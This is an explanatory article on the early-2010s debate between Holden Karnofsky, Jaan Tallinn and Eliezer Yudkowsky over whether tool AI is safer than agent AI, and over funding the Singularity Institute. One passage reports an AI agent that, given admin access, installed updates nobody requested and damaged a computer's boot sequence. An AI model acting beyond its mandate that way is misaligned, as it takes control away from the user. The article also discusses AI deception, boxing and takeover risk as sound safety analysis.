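# Tool AI versus agent AI: the dispute over which is safer, and how early AI risk estimates were made and paid for

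## Who argued about tool AI and agent AI, and what was at stake?

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for a very capable artificial intelligence. A tool, such as a route planner, works out which action would best serve a given purpose and shows the result to a person, who decides whether to act. An agent, such as a car that plans a route and then drives it, works out the best action and carries it out itself. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a professional charity evaluator, argued that engineers could build even an AI far more intelligent than people as a tool, and that it would then be much safer than an agent. He directed the argument at the Singularity Institute, a small research charity whose staff, as he read their publications, assumed that such an AI would be an agent.

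People had repeatedly asked Karnofsky's organisation whether the institute was a good place to donate, so the debate about how to design AI was also, from the start, about one charity and the people who ran it.

### The people and the organisations

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which studies charities and advises donors on where their money will do the most good. In 2012 he was one of its two executive directors. GiveWell had concentrated on fields such as international aid, but a new programme, GiveWell Labs, let its staff consider giving opportunities of any kind, including the Singularity Institute.

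Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI or SI in writing of the period), which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky was its best-known thinker, and the Sequences, his large collection of online essays on rationality, was standard reading on the discussion forum LessWrong. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed several of the staff and took notes. They said they were laying the theoretical groundwork for a safe AI, publishing papers so that academics would take them seriously, and looking for people who might one day join a team to build such an AI. One of their main theoretical problems was how a program could keep the same overall goal while rewriting its own code. The institute's budget was about half a million dollars a year. Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director by the time of the 2012 exchange, wrote much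 of its explanatory material.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, was a donor. According to the staff, he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. In the call and emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said that he knew little of the institute's research and valued the institute chiefly for having pointed out the problem. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who cares about a cure and not about the commercial by-products of looking for one.

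### The institute's argument

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do intellectual work across all domains at or above human level. The people in this dispute often meant something stronger. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote of a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Tallinn settled on a system that does every intellectual task, including programming, better than the best human teams. In June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn needed several emails to clarify what the machine they were discussing could do.

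A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. A system that maximises one picks the action it predicts will lead to the highest score, and anything the rule leaves out does not affect that score. If the rule scores only how soon a parcel arrives, a plan that saves a minute by running over a pedestrian scores higher than one that does not. Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI whose goals are compatible with what humans want, and people in the debate called any other AGI "Unfriendly".

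With these terms Karnofsky condensed the institute's case into six steps, which he offered as his own impression of what its staff believed:

1. There is some chance that somebody will create an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and will act to maximise it.
3. Its superior intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world to that end, and humans will not be able to stop it.
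4. It is therefore crucial that the function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. An AGI with such a function would change the world for the better; an AGI without one would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Unless its makers take great care, the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of the things that are possible.
6. Somebody must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first powerful AGI, and either build the AGI on that theory or pass the theory to the people who will.

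The dispute over tool AI is mainly about the assumption that an AGI will act to maximise a utility function. If programmers can build an AGI that calculates and reports but has no such drive, the assumption can't be used to argue that a theory of Friendliness is needed. Karnofsky complained that he could find almost no public defence of the assumption by anyone at the institute.

Karnofsky was a critic, but his summary is fairly close to what the institute's own people wrote. Supporters had referred him to Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) as the clearest and most recent account of the basics. That paper reviews the evidence on three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an "intelligence explosion"; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything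 we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit. The main difference is that Karnofsky emphasized the utility function, putting it near the front, while Muehlhauser and Salamon's abstract puts the explosion there.

*The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) defines an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from AI comparable to humans to systems far more capable than all of humanity. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people could design an even better machine, which could do the same.

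A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman AI that is too fast for people to react to. Tallinn considered every form of it dangerous, because people could neither correct its course nor reverse it. Karnofsky objected that the institute's picture combined two separate assumptions, a sudden rise and a computer that rewrites its own source code. He pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting themselves, because programmers understood the procedure and the hardware ran it faster and more reliably than any human could. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, a machine might just as suddenly become far better than people at forecasting the results of actions, and do nothing except report its forecasts. Tallinn replied that he had not considered such a scenario, but by the next day he had answered that the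 danger would return if somebody simply connected a trivial program with a measurable goal to the forecasting machine. Still, Karnofsky's example seems to establish his narrow point that a fast takeoff does not by itself determine whether the result is a tool or an agent.

### From the first blog post to the replies

Karnofsky set out GiveWell's first position in a short blog post, *Singularity Summit*, on 29 June 2010. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that managing them deserved serious discussion, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He admitted that he knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. In January 2012 he confirmed in a comment that he still held these views.

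The February 2011 interview did not bring the two sides much closer on the donation question. Karnofsky told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an Unfriendly AI threatens human survival, but he doubted that this team's work would help. He said that the people who ought to be better judges than he was mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments or disagree with them. Using stock-market terms, he asked whether he should tell existing donors to "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop). When the staff named Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as their two biggest endorsers, Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

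Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky said that the institute's work seemed a bit like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Amodei was more doubtful, and thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever happened. Karnofsky also asked why a computer that could calculate the effects of different actions could not just report them. He called this an "Oracle AI", a common name for a system that only answers questions. Tallinn answered that the hard part would be making the calculation itself safe.

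The two men continued by email from 12 May to 24 June, and on 15 May Karnofsky introduced the comparison with Google Maps that he made famous a year later. By the end they had found where they differed. Karnofsky expected that if an AGI appeared suddenly, it would be a tool. Tallinn agreed that this was possible, but thought it very unlikely that the first AGI would be a tool that had no side effects and was never used to create another class of AGI. He thought this disagreement alone was enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently. Karnofsky thought their differences had more to do with philosophy (how to act on low probabilities, for instance) and with guesses about how people would use an AI than with computer science.

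On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, raising three objections to its case. First, an AGI that maximised a supposedly Friendly function would still be extraordinarily dangerous, because its makers would be relying entirely on an untested theory. Second, the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Third, its scenario required many specific things to all be true. He also criticised the institute as an organisation, citing, among other things, weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and a large theft in 2009. Amodei and Muehlhauser were among those who had commented on a draft. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing, and he put the point about tools in the second group.

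Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Over the summer of 2012, Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools and Muehlhauser answered most of the rest. Muehlhauser marked both replies, together with a long comment on reforms at the institute, as its authorised response, and counted 13,940 words in all. Karnofsky responded in the comments under each. *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell Labs, records a discussion of the institute's plans between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013.

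### What hung on the answer

Everyone in the exchange took the danger from advanced AI seriously, but they disagreed about what to do, and first about which kind of AI is safer. If Karnofsky was right, people who wanted a safe AGI should build one that only reports, inspect its reasoning, and use it to run experiments before letting any AI act on its own. Work on Friendliness done without such a tool would then probably be obsolete before anyone needed it. If Yudkowsky was right, a powerful tool would have hidden dangers of its own, and its builders would need much the same expertise as the builders of a Friendly agent.

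The second disagreement was over whether the institute deserved donations. Karnofsky advised against giving, partly because of the tool argument. He believed that the institute encouraged people to build agents, the more dangerous kind of AI, so its work would raise the risk of human extinction if it had any effect, though he thought no effect was far more likely. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, pointed out that this reasoning depended heavily on tools being a safer path. Both sides agreed that Friendly AI is very hard. If tools are no safer, he argued, then the objection that a Friendly AGI would still be dangerous amounts only to the claim that a theory of Friendliness can at best reduce the risk, which the institute had been saying all along.

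That reply is sound but incomplete, because the disagreement about tools does not settle the one about the organisation. Karnofsky could be wrong about tools and still have valid complaints about how the institute was run. If building a safe tool required the specialists the institute hoped to employ, it could be worth funding even if he were right about tools. Muehlhauser also argued to donors that AI was the most important threat to humanity's survival, because a Friendly AI could prevent the others. He added that the institute could take on unusual projects that a university group such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could not. He conceded that if somebody started a more effective and equally flexible organisation, his own should probably close and try to move its donors and best people there.

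Some supporters argued that even a minute chance of the institute succeeding justified a donation, because the whole human future was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny probability of a vast payoff can dominate any calculation of expected value. In the comments under the 2010 post, he wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the figures, but would not invest on the basis of a probability that nobody knew how to estimate. The institute's staff told him in the February 2011 interview that they did not rely on the argument either. Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about threats to human survival could put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they make grants later, and state publicly that they meant it for organisations working on such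 threats.

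## What makes a system a tool or an agent?

In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent each follow two instructions. The first, which they share, is "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D". An agent's second instruction is to execute action A, while a tool's is to summarise the calculation in a user-friendly way, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also give a high P.

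P is whatever the user cares about in the calculation, such as minutes saved on a journey. Karnofsky limited D to the information the program already has, because collecting data is itself a way of acting on the world. A tool works with the data it has, though it might take a few simple, safe actions that its programmers have allowed in advance, such as querying a Google service. If more data would help, the tool reports that and explains why.

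A tool is instructed only to calculate what would make P large and show the result, not to make P large, so Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe it as wanting anything. He admitted that one could fit a utility function to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps, but he saw no single number that Google Maps works to increase. His definition applies only where programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does next. He believed they could do so in nearly all modern software, and gave a "black box" copy of a human mind as a possible exception.

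### The program, line by line

Karnofsky worked the idea out in his emails to Tallinn. On 13 May 2011 he sent a program of two lines, which predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. There the user has to think of the action. Five days later he sent a longer version that searches for the action itself, and he called it the Google Maps AGI. It runs like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky thought it needed to understand what a speaker wants only as well as a person does.
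2. A loop goes through all possible actions, which form a fixed list.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` works out the outcome from a fixed data set, larger than any human could process. Karnofsky imagined the human method of prediction running on better hardware.
4. `utility_function` gives the predicted outcome a score.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, the program stores it together with the action.
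6. When the list runs out, `report` shows the leading action. It breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In an invented example, a driver wants to get to the airport quickly but dislikes tolls. A route planner starts each route at 100 points and subtracts one point per minute of travel and two per euro of toll.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Score |
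|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 34 | €6 | 54 |
| Ring road | 41 | none | 59 |
| City centre | 38 | €2 | 58 |

The loop stores the motorway first, replaces it with the ring road, and then keeps the ring road because the city centre scores one point less. A tool then displays the ring road. To make an agent, a programmer keeps the earlier lines and replaces `report` with an instruction to drive, and the car sets off along the ring road. A driver using the tool can look at the result, remember that she is late, and lower the penalty to half a point per euro, which puts the motorway ahead with 63 points. If she uses the agent, she has to think of this before the car leaves or else interrupt it.

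Most of the difficulty is hidden inside the functions. Karnofsky thought `prediction_function` was the only one that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn said it was also the one that worried him, and later called it a rug that all the potential issues had been swept under. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, listed four things nobody had explained: how the program understands what the user wants, models the world, finds a good action, and explains that action to the user.

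Finding a good action is difficult because no program can check every possible one. Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start designing a route planner with A* search, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance to decide which paths to try first. Faster versions guarantee only a path within a known factor of the best one. So in practice, "the action that maximises P" means a good action that the program's search method found, and two programs with the same P may recommend different actions. This is a fair correction to the pseudocode, but it applies equally to agents and tools.

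### Is the last line really the only difference?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that an agent could start on a plan to kill people one after another, but the same plan would score badly for a tool because the people following it would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. The outcome of an action depends on who carries it out, so `prediction_function` may return different results for a tool and an agent even when everything else is the same.

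What the program predicts also matters. It could score each route by what would happen if the driver took it, or score each possible display by what would happen after the driver saw it. Suppose that drivers who see the ring road recommended tend to ignore the advice and take the motorway, which scores 54 points, while drivers who see the city centre recommended follow the advice, which scores 58. A program that scores routes will recommend the ring road, but one that scores displays will recommend the city centre because that leads to the better result. The program that scores displays chooses its output for its effect on the world, so it behaves like an agent even though it can only put words on a screen.

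Karnofsky's pseudocode scores the routes before it runs `report`. Armstrong doubted that reporting could stay so simple in a superintelligent system. The best plan for a large goal would probably be a long series of payments, emails and typed commands, which nobody could judge without a good summary, so the program would need a criterion for good summaries. If the criterion is that people approve of the summary, the program is again choosing what to display for its effect. Armstrong concluded that this criterion plays the same role as the Friendly utility function in an agent, and that a tool is only slightly safer. One commenter replied that Karnofsky probably had in mind something more transparent and much less powerful. That seems right for Google Maps, where the summary is a line on a map, but Karnofsky meant his definition to cover an AGI as well.

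### Boxes, oracles, genies and sovereigns

A boxed AI is an agent that people confine, for instance by cutting it off from the internet and letting it communicate only through text. It may have goals that are hostile to its keepers, who rely on the box to stop it from pursuing those goals. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute usually meant something like this by "Oracle AI". He described a tool as having no goals and not needing to be boxed.

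The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted AGIs into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which fulfil wishes; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Tallinn passed this classification on to Karnofsky in May 2011, and it later became the first part of chapter ten of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the airport example, an oracle names the route, a genie drives the passenger there, and a sovereign manages her travel in general and works out for itself which trips she needs. By Karnofsky's definition, genies and sovereigns are both agents.

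It is harder to settle whether a tool differs from an oracle, partly because Karnofsky changed how he used the terms. In an email of 26 May 2011 he called the Google Maps AGI "a form of Oracle", but a year later he said tools and oracles were importantly different. By then he took "oracle" to mean either a boxed agent or an AI with a utility function that makes it "wish" to answer questions helpfully, and he thought such a function would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly one. He argued that a tool might misread a question and put the wrong option first, but would have no reason to trick anybody.

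Yudkowsky wrote about a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" instead of adopting the new name. He meant an oracle that answers with plans and does not rewrite its own code. In 2011, Tallinn had similarly suspected that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well short of humans at some crucial skill such as programming, or "an oracle in disguise". He also doubted that anyone could easily define a class of AI without goals. An oracle might have the implicit goal of making its answers true, he wrote, and nearly every AI system contains parts that explicitly maximise something.

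Readers argued about the same point under Armstrong's post. One thought a tool AI was just an oracle that proposes plans. Another replied that an oracle has a lasting goal, such as answering questions well in general, which gives it a motive to influence things beyond the current question, while a tool has no goal beyond that question. The first reader then asked how an oracle's goal differs from the rule a tool uses to choose its output. They worked towards the answer that it depends on whether the system scores an answer partly by the consequences of giving it, which is also the difference between scoring displays and scoring routes.

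On this reading, "tool" is narrower than "oracle" because it excludes systems that choose answers for their effect on the listener. "Oracle" covers any system that answers questions. Karnofsky described the narrower category clearly enough to discuss, although he did not show how to build an AGI that belongs to it.

### Testing the definition on real programs

Chess engines fit the definition well. An engine such as Rybka, one of Karnofsky's examples, can show a player the moves it rates highest or play them itself. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top answers with their scores instead. Explaining a recommendation is harder than displaying it. Yudkowsky wrote that if someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the answer is a search tree with billions of possible move sequences.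 A program that shows the move and its score without explaining the choice does only part of what Karnofsky asked of a tool.

A self-driving car is an agent, even though the passenger chooses where to go. An ordinary car is less clear, because it adjusts its fuel mix and stability control without the driver's approval. Yudkowsky used this example, along with computers that reallocate memory without the user's approval, against Karnofsky's claim that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. They disagreed partly because Karnofsky meant whole software packages, including the display that the user sees, while Yudkowsky was counting lines of code. Google Maps also manages memory without the user's approval, but the user still does the driving. Whether a system counts as a tool therefore depends on where the system ends and which of its actions are being considered.

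High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. A programmer could show the same calculation to a human trader instead, but the opportunity would be gone before the trader had read it. These programs are agents by Karnofsky's definition, even though they have no general intelligence.

System administrators use the word "tool" in another sense. The blog post *tools vs automation* (2011) gives the example of creating a user account, which once took ten or more steps by hand. A tool such as the Linux command `useradd` helps an administrator do the job faster and more accurately. Automation eliminates the task by having a system check the personnel database, create accounts for new employees and suspend the accounts of people who have left. Karnofsky's definition fits neither program well, because neither searches for the best action, and `useradd` acts as soon as somebody runs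 it. One of Armstrong's readers similarly complained that a power drill is a tool in the ordinary sense and still does things in the world.

An administrator can automate such a job gradually. She might run the script by hand at first, then have the system propose accounts for her to approve, and finally let it handle the routine ones without her approval. Karnofsky allowed for something similar in a tool, which could skip human review of particular data-collection steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. But a system that carries out steps without review is executing actions, so by his own two instructions it has become an agent for that part of its work.

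A chatbot that only writes text is a tool in the sense that its user decides whether and how to act on its answers. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged that AI had become much more general than people on the tool side would have predicted, but was still "extremely non-agentic". Such a chatbot differs from Karnofsky's program, though, because it has no list of scored actions to display. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours answers that have a certain effect on the reader.

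If the developers let the same chatbot run commands on a computer, it becomes an agent without any change to the underlying model. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* describes how Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an AI agent to log in to his desktop computer from his laptop, without knowing the desktop's network address. The first attempt failed, and the agent tried one network program after another until it found the machine and connected. Shlegeris's account had full administrator rights there. The agent then began installing updates, which he had not requested, and the computer ended up with a damaged boot sequence. If the software had only been able to print commands, the updates would have been a suggestion he could ignore.

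Some users now give such systems standing instructions. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that the programmer David Crawshaw wrote for a nightly job. In it, Crawshaw tells the AI to fetch the latest changes to a piece of software, reapply the user's own changes, check that the result works and replace the current version. The prompt includes no step for a person to approve the replacement.

### One line or several?

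It's hard to put all of these programs in a single order from tool to agent, because they differ in several ways at once.

| System | Who carries out the action | Who sets the goal | How long it runs without a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine used for analysis | The player | The programmers | One position |
| Self-driving car | The car | The passenger | Up to a whole journey |
| Trading program | The program | The trading firm | Many orders |
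| Automated user accounts | The system | The administrator | Indefinitely |
| Text-only chatbot | The user | The user | One answer |
| Shlegeris's agent | The agent | Shlegeris, but it went beyond his request | A series of commands |
| Crawshaw's nightly job | The AI system | The user | Every night, until somebody stops it |

The trading program acts constantly, but the firm has fixed its goal completely. Shlegeris's agent ran for far less time and still did something nobody had asked for. People can therefore disagree about whether the same system is a tool if some define a tool by whether it acts and others by whether it has goals. LessWrong's wiki entry, which credits Karnofsky with the term, combines both definitions by contrasting a tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior". In the reading group's discussion *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, one participant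 summarised Bostrom as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and also suggested that an agent in the relevant sense might need some notion of itself.

A program proposed in the comments under Armstrong's post is hard to classify for the same reason. The program receives a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, scores higher the faster it proves or disproves the statement, and resets to its initial state after every problem. Its inventor accepted that it was a tool AI but said it was also an agent, because it has a utility function. By Karnofsky's definition it is a tool, since it only reports a proof.

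Karnofsky's distinction is sharp for any single action, because once the system has calculated what to do, either a person decides whether to do it or nobody does. For a whole system, the distinction is a matter of degree, because the system may need approval for some actions but not others, and may run for a second or a year between checks. His two instructions do not address the separate question of who sets the goal.

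Even the clearest part of the definition depends on how much the person's decision matters. Somebody who approves every suggestion without reading it is still, formally, using a tool. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

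## Why did Karnofsky think a tool would be safer?

In his 2012 post, Karnofsky called a tool-AGI dangerous but much safer than an agent, even one built on the best theory of Friendliness that anyone could reasonably hope for. He thought ordinary software already works as a tool. He argued that an AGI built the same way would have no reason to deceive anybody, so people could check its advice and correct mistakes before acting on it. Yudkowsky and Tallinn disputed most of this, and Karnofsky later became less sure of some of it.

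### Is ordinary software a tool?

Karnofsky counted Google Search and Siri as tools in the same sense as Google Maps. In a June 2011 email included in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, he described nearly all software to date as a partner that makes predictions and suggestions. He wrote that people connect it to something that acts only once they are very confident that this is safe. Programs were overtaking humans in one surprising field after another while still working this way. He therefore thought people should expect an AGI to be a tool by default, and that anyone who expected something else should explain why.

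Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had looked only for examples that fitted his view. He added factory robots to the counterexamples mentioned earlier, memory allocation and trading programs. These robots move their own arms instead of flashing lights on a bracelet to tell a worker how to move. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he argued that people notice the small part of software that communicates with them and overlook the rest. Programmers make software ask for human approval when that is worth the trouble, and he argued that more often than not it isn't. Some AI programs do depend on human help, but mostly where people can still do something the program can't. With some theorem provers, for instance, the person advises the program by suggesting a route to the proof, which the program then follows.

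He also doubted that ordinary software was a good guide to AGI. He wrote that a programmer who keeps extending a route planner to plan more things will not end up with an AGI, and that experienced people know this. Karnofsky found it plausible that an AGI would need a substantially different approach, but he didn't see which of the differences would make it better to prove a design safe in advance than to build a tool.

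The idea was also less obvious to specialists than Karnofsky had supposed. Yudkowsky wrote that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted humans and AIs to merge. A reader replied that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did consider tools the most likely approach. Karnofsky (2016) recalled in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had guessed the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts shared the institute's worries. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that he saw no AI researchers use an argument like his against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it was published, and that he concluded the distinction was less likely to be important.

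In the April 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but added that developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it. Another participant, in the same discussion on a sister forum, noted that Karnofsky had mainly been arguing against the idea that an AGI must be an agent, and that this narrower claim fitted the systems of the time. The agents described earlier, which run commands on a user's computer without asking, came later and count against his stronger claim that people should expect a tool by default.

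### Leaving out the instruction to act

Karnofsky thought intelligence probably always involves scoring several possible actions before taking any of them, though he wasn't highly confident. He expected programmers to be able to separate the scoring from the acting in an AGI, as they can in ordinary software.

Karnofsky also argued that if nobody can divide some AGI in this way, as with the "black box" copy of a human mind, then nobody can give it a carefully designed utility function either, and the institute's theory is no use. He asked the institute to name a path to AGI on which programmers could deliberately design the utility function but could not replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate.

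This is a good reply to the institute because it holds even if some AGIs can't be tools, but it doesn't show that a tool would be as easy to build as an agent. By 2016 Karnofsky had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. He wrote in the longer Open Philanthropy document that this method might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had known of this possibility in 2012 but had thought it unlikely. He did not abandon the idea of tools, but he now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

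Yudkowsky objected that the calculation itself may involve a great deal of activity. His example was Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People could not find such solutions with their innate planning ability, so they had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a better method. A planner meant to outdo humanity on such problems must therefore be able to do original computer science and write its own code. One commenter added that a system that writes and runs programs for its own internal experiments seems much more effective than a chess program with a fixed search method, and potentially much riskier. Deleting the last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode would not remove any of this activity.

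Karnofsky modelled his prediction function on human prediction. He told Tallinn that people can work out what an action would lead to without performing it, so he didn't see why a computer's predictions should interfere with the world.

Many people he spoke to expected an AGI to emerge from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both ideas. A program that improves itself needs some way to tell which changes are improvements. A chess program can test changes by playing against itself, because programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate the whole world. He concluded that any program able to recognise improvements in general intelligence would probably be an AGI already, and people could use it as a tool. If they wanted to improve it further, they could run a process that stops after a set number of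 rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produces a new tool.

Tallinn expected development to be less orderly. Programmers already use a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, to compile its own next version, and he thought they would use early versions of an AGI similarly. Karnofsky agreed that developers would use their tools to build better ones, but he expected people to stay in charge of each step. His stopping rule limits how long the process runs but doesn't ensure that the final program still only reports. Somebody would have to check that, and the final program might be much harder to understand than the first.

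Some people also worried that a tool might do something dangerous to get the data it needed. Karnofsky answered that a tool, as he defined it, works from a fixed data set. This answer is consistent, but a program that has to wait for permission to get more data will usually learn more slowly than one that doesn't.

### Would a tool have a reason to deceive?

Karnofsky expected that a tool-AGI, like Google Maps, would gain nothing from misleading its users. Much of his safety argument depends on this, because people can supervise a program through its reports only if the reports are honest. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he specified that the parts of the program that print the results and answer the user's questions must each follow a fixed procedure that is not driven by a utility function.

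Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could do this job. He wrote that human brains may well produce speech by reasoning about consequences, such as what the listener will understand, even though talking may not feel like pursuing a goal. A report also has to leave things out, because every action has more consequences than anyone could read about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the AI doesn't know that people value music, it may not mention the difference. To decide what to mention, it needs to know a lot about what the user cares about, just as a Friendly AI would.

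Karnofsky was right that a program needs some kind of goal to have a motive for lying. But users need more than a tool with no motive to lie. Even without a goal, a tool can leave out a fact that would have changed the user's mind, and the user will not know to ask about it.

### Testing a design and proving it safe

Karnofsky argued against Friendly agents by imagining that the institute had done everything well. In his scenario, it has built an AGI and has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the AGI's utility function is Friendly. The argument has been checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. Karnofsky thought that if the institute then switched the AGI on, there was a more than 90% chance of an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AGI would cause.

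Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography. After decades of research into security proofs, cryptographers still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of "security". Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger. A utility function might express its makers' values correctly, but those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated. Or the function might be fine, but the AGI's model of the world might contain an error that showed up only after the AGI had changed a great deal. These worries reflected his general belief that complex plans usually fail when people can't try something, see how it goes and adjust.

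Yudkowsky objected that Karnofsky had no way of knowing such a figure. He argued that the human mind is only finitely complex, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and that the number of traps in designing a Friendly AI must be finite too. He asked what Karnofsky already knew that all those intelligent people would miss. If humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for guessing wrong, Yudkowsky wrote, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".

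He also suspected that Karnofsky was picturing a caricature in which the institute relies on mathematical proof for everything. The proofs the institute had in mind would show that an AI keeps its goal while rewriting itself. Most goals that seem plausible at first glance would lead an AI that kept them to kill everyone, so he considered 90% an understatement if the institute relied only on such proofs. Safety would have to come mainly from proving the right thing, with some way for the AI to detect errors in what its makers had specified.

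Yudkowsky's criticism of the number is fair, since Karnofsky had essentially attached a figure to an intuition. But although the problem is finite and so has a solution, a team may not find it on the first attempt. Karnofsky had also said that the institute would not have the two hundred years without a penalty. His point that people should be much less confident in an untested design than in a tested one doesn't depend on the figure, and it is hard to dispute.

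Karnofsky proposed a procedure for testing a tool, using AIXI as his example. AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general agent by the researcher Marcus Hutter, and Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that somebody had found an efficient approximation of it.

1. The program computes the best policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), prints it in a readable form and answers questions about its effects. It contains no code for carrying the policy out.
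2. People examine the policy. If it looks destructive, they change the program, for instance by changing what it maximises, and run it again.
3. Once a policy looks safe and desirable, people carry it out by other means.
4. They repeat this until the program reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more.

Yudkowsky replied that the procedure would already fail at the printing stage. AIXI predicts what it will observe by combining a huge range of possible programs, and nobody knows what any of them represents. One might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms no human would recognise. Its plans are just output signals, so printing them would produce nothing readable. Nobody knew how to give AIXI a goal about the outside world either, because it can only maximise something calculated from its own input.

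Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI because it was precise, not because it was promising, and that software developers had often solved similar problems. Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but its map shows a driver what it predicts and why. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought the reasons for its output would be considerably harder to work out. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations. They left that question open, though someone could have settled it by asking the developers.

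Karnofsky also asked for examples of software that developers had needed to prove safe before running it. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof, because an attacker can work out the secret key by measuring how long a real computer takes to run the scheme. So developers in some fields have good reason to do careful theoretical work before running anything, but even in those fields theory alone has not been enough.

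Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both wanted an AI that people could understand, but Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to be understandable by default. He planned to keep parts of a Friendly AI comprehensible to its programmers and guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), his strategy was still to gather people who could map out all the theoretical problems in advance.

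Later developments favoured Yudkowsky on this point. In 2012 Karnofsky guessed that it was generally possible to see how a program reaches its results. In 2016 he wrote that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning both seem to make this extremely hard. This weakens his case for tools, because a person who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan has much less basis for deciding whether to approve it.

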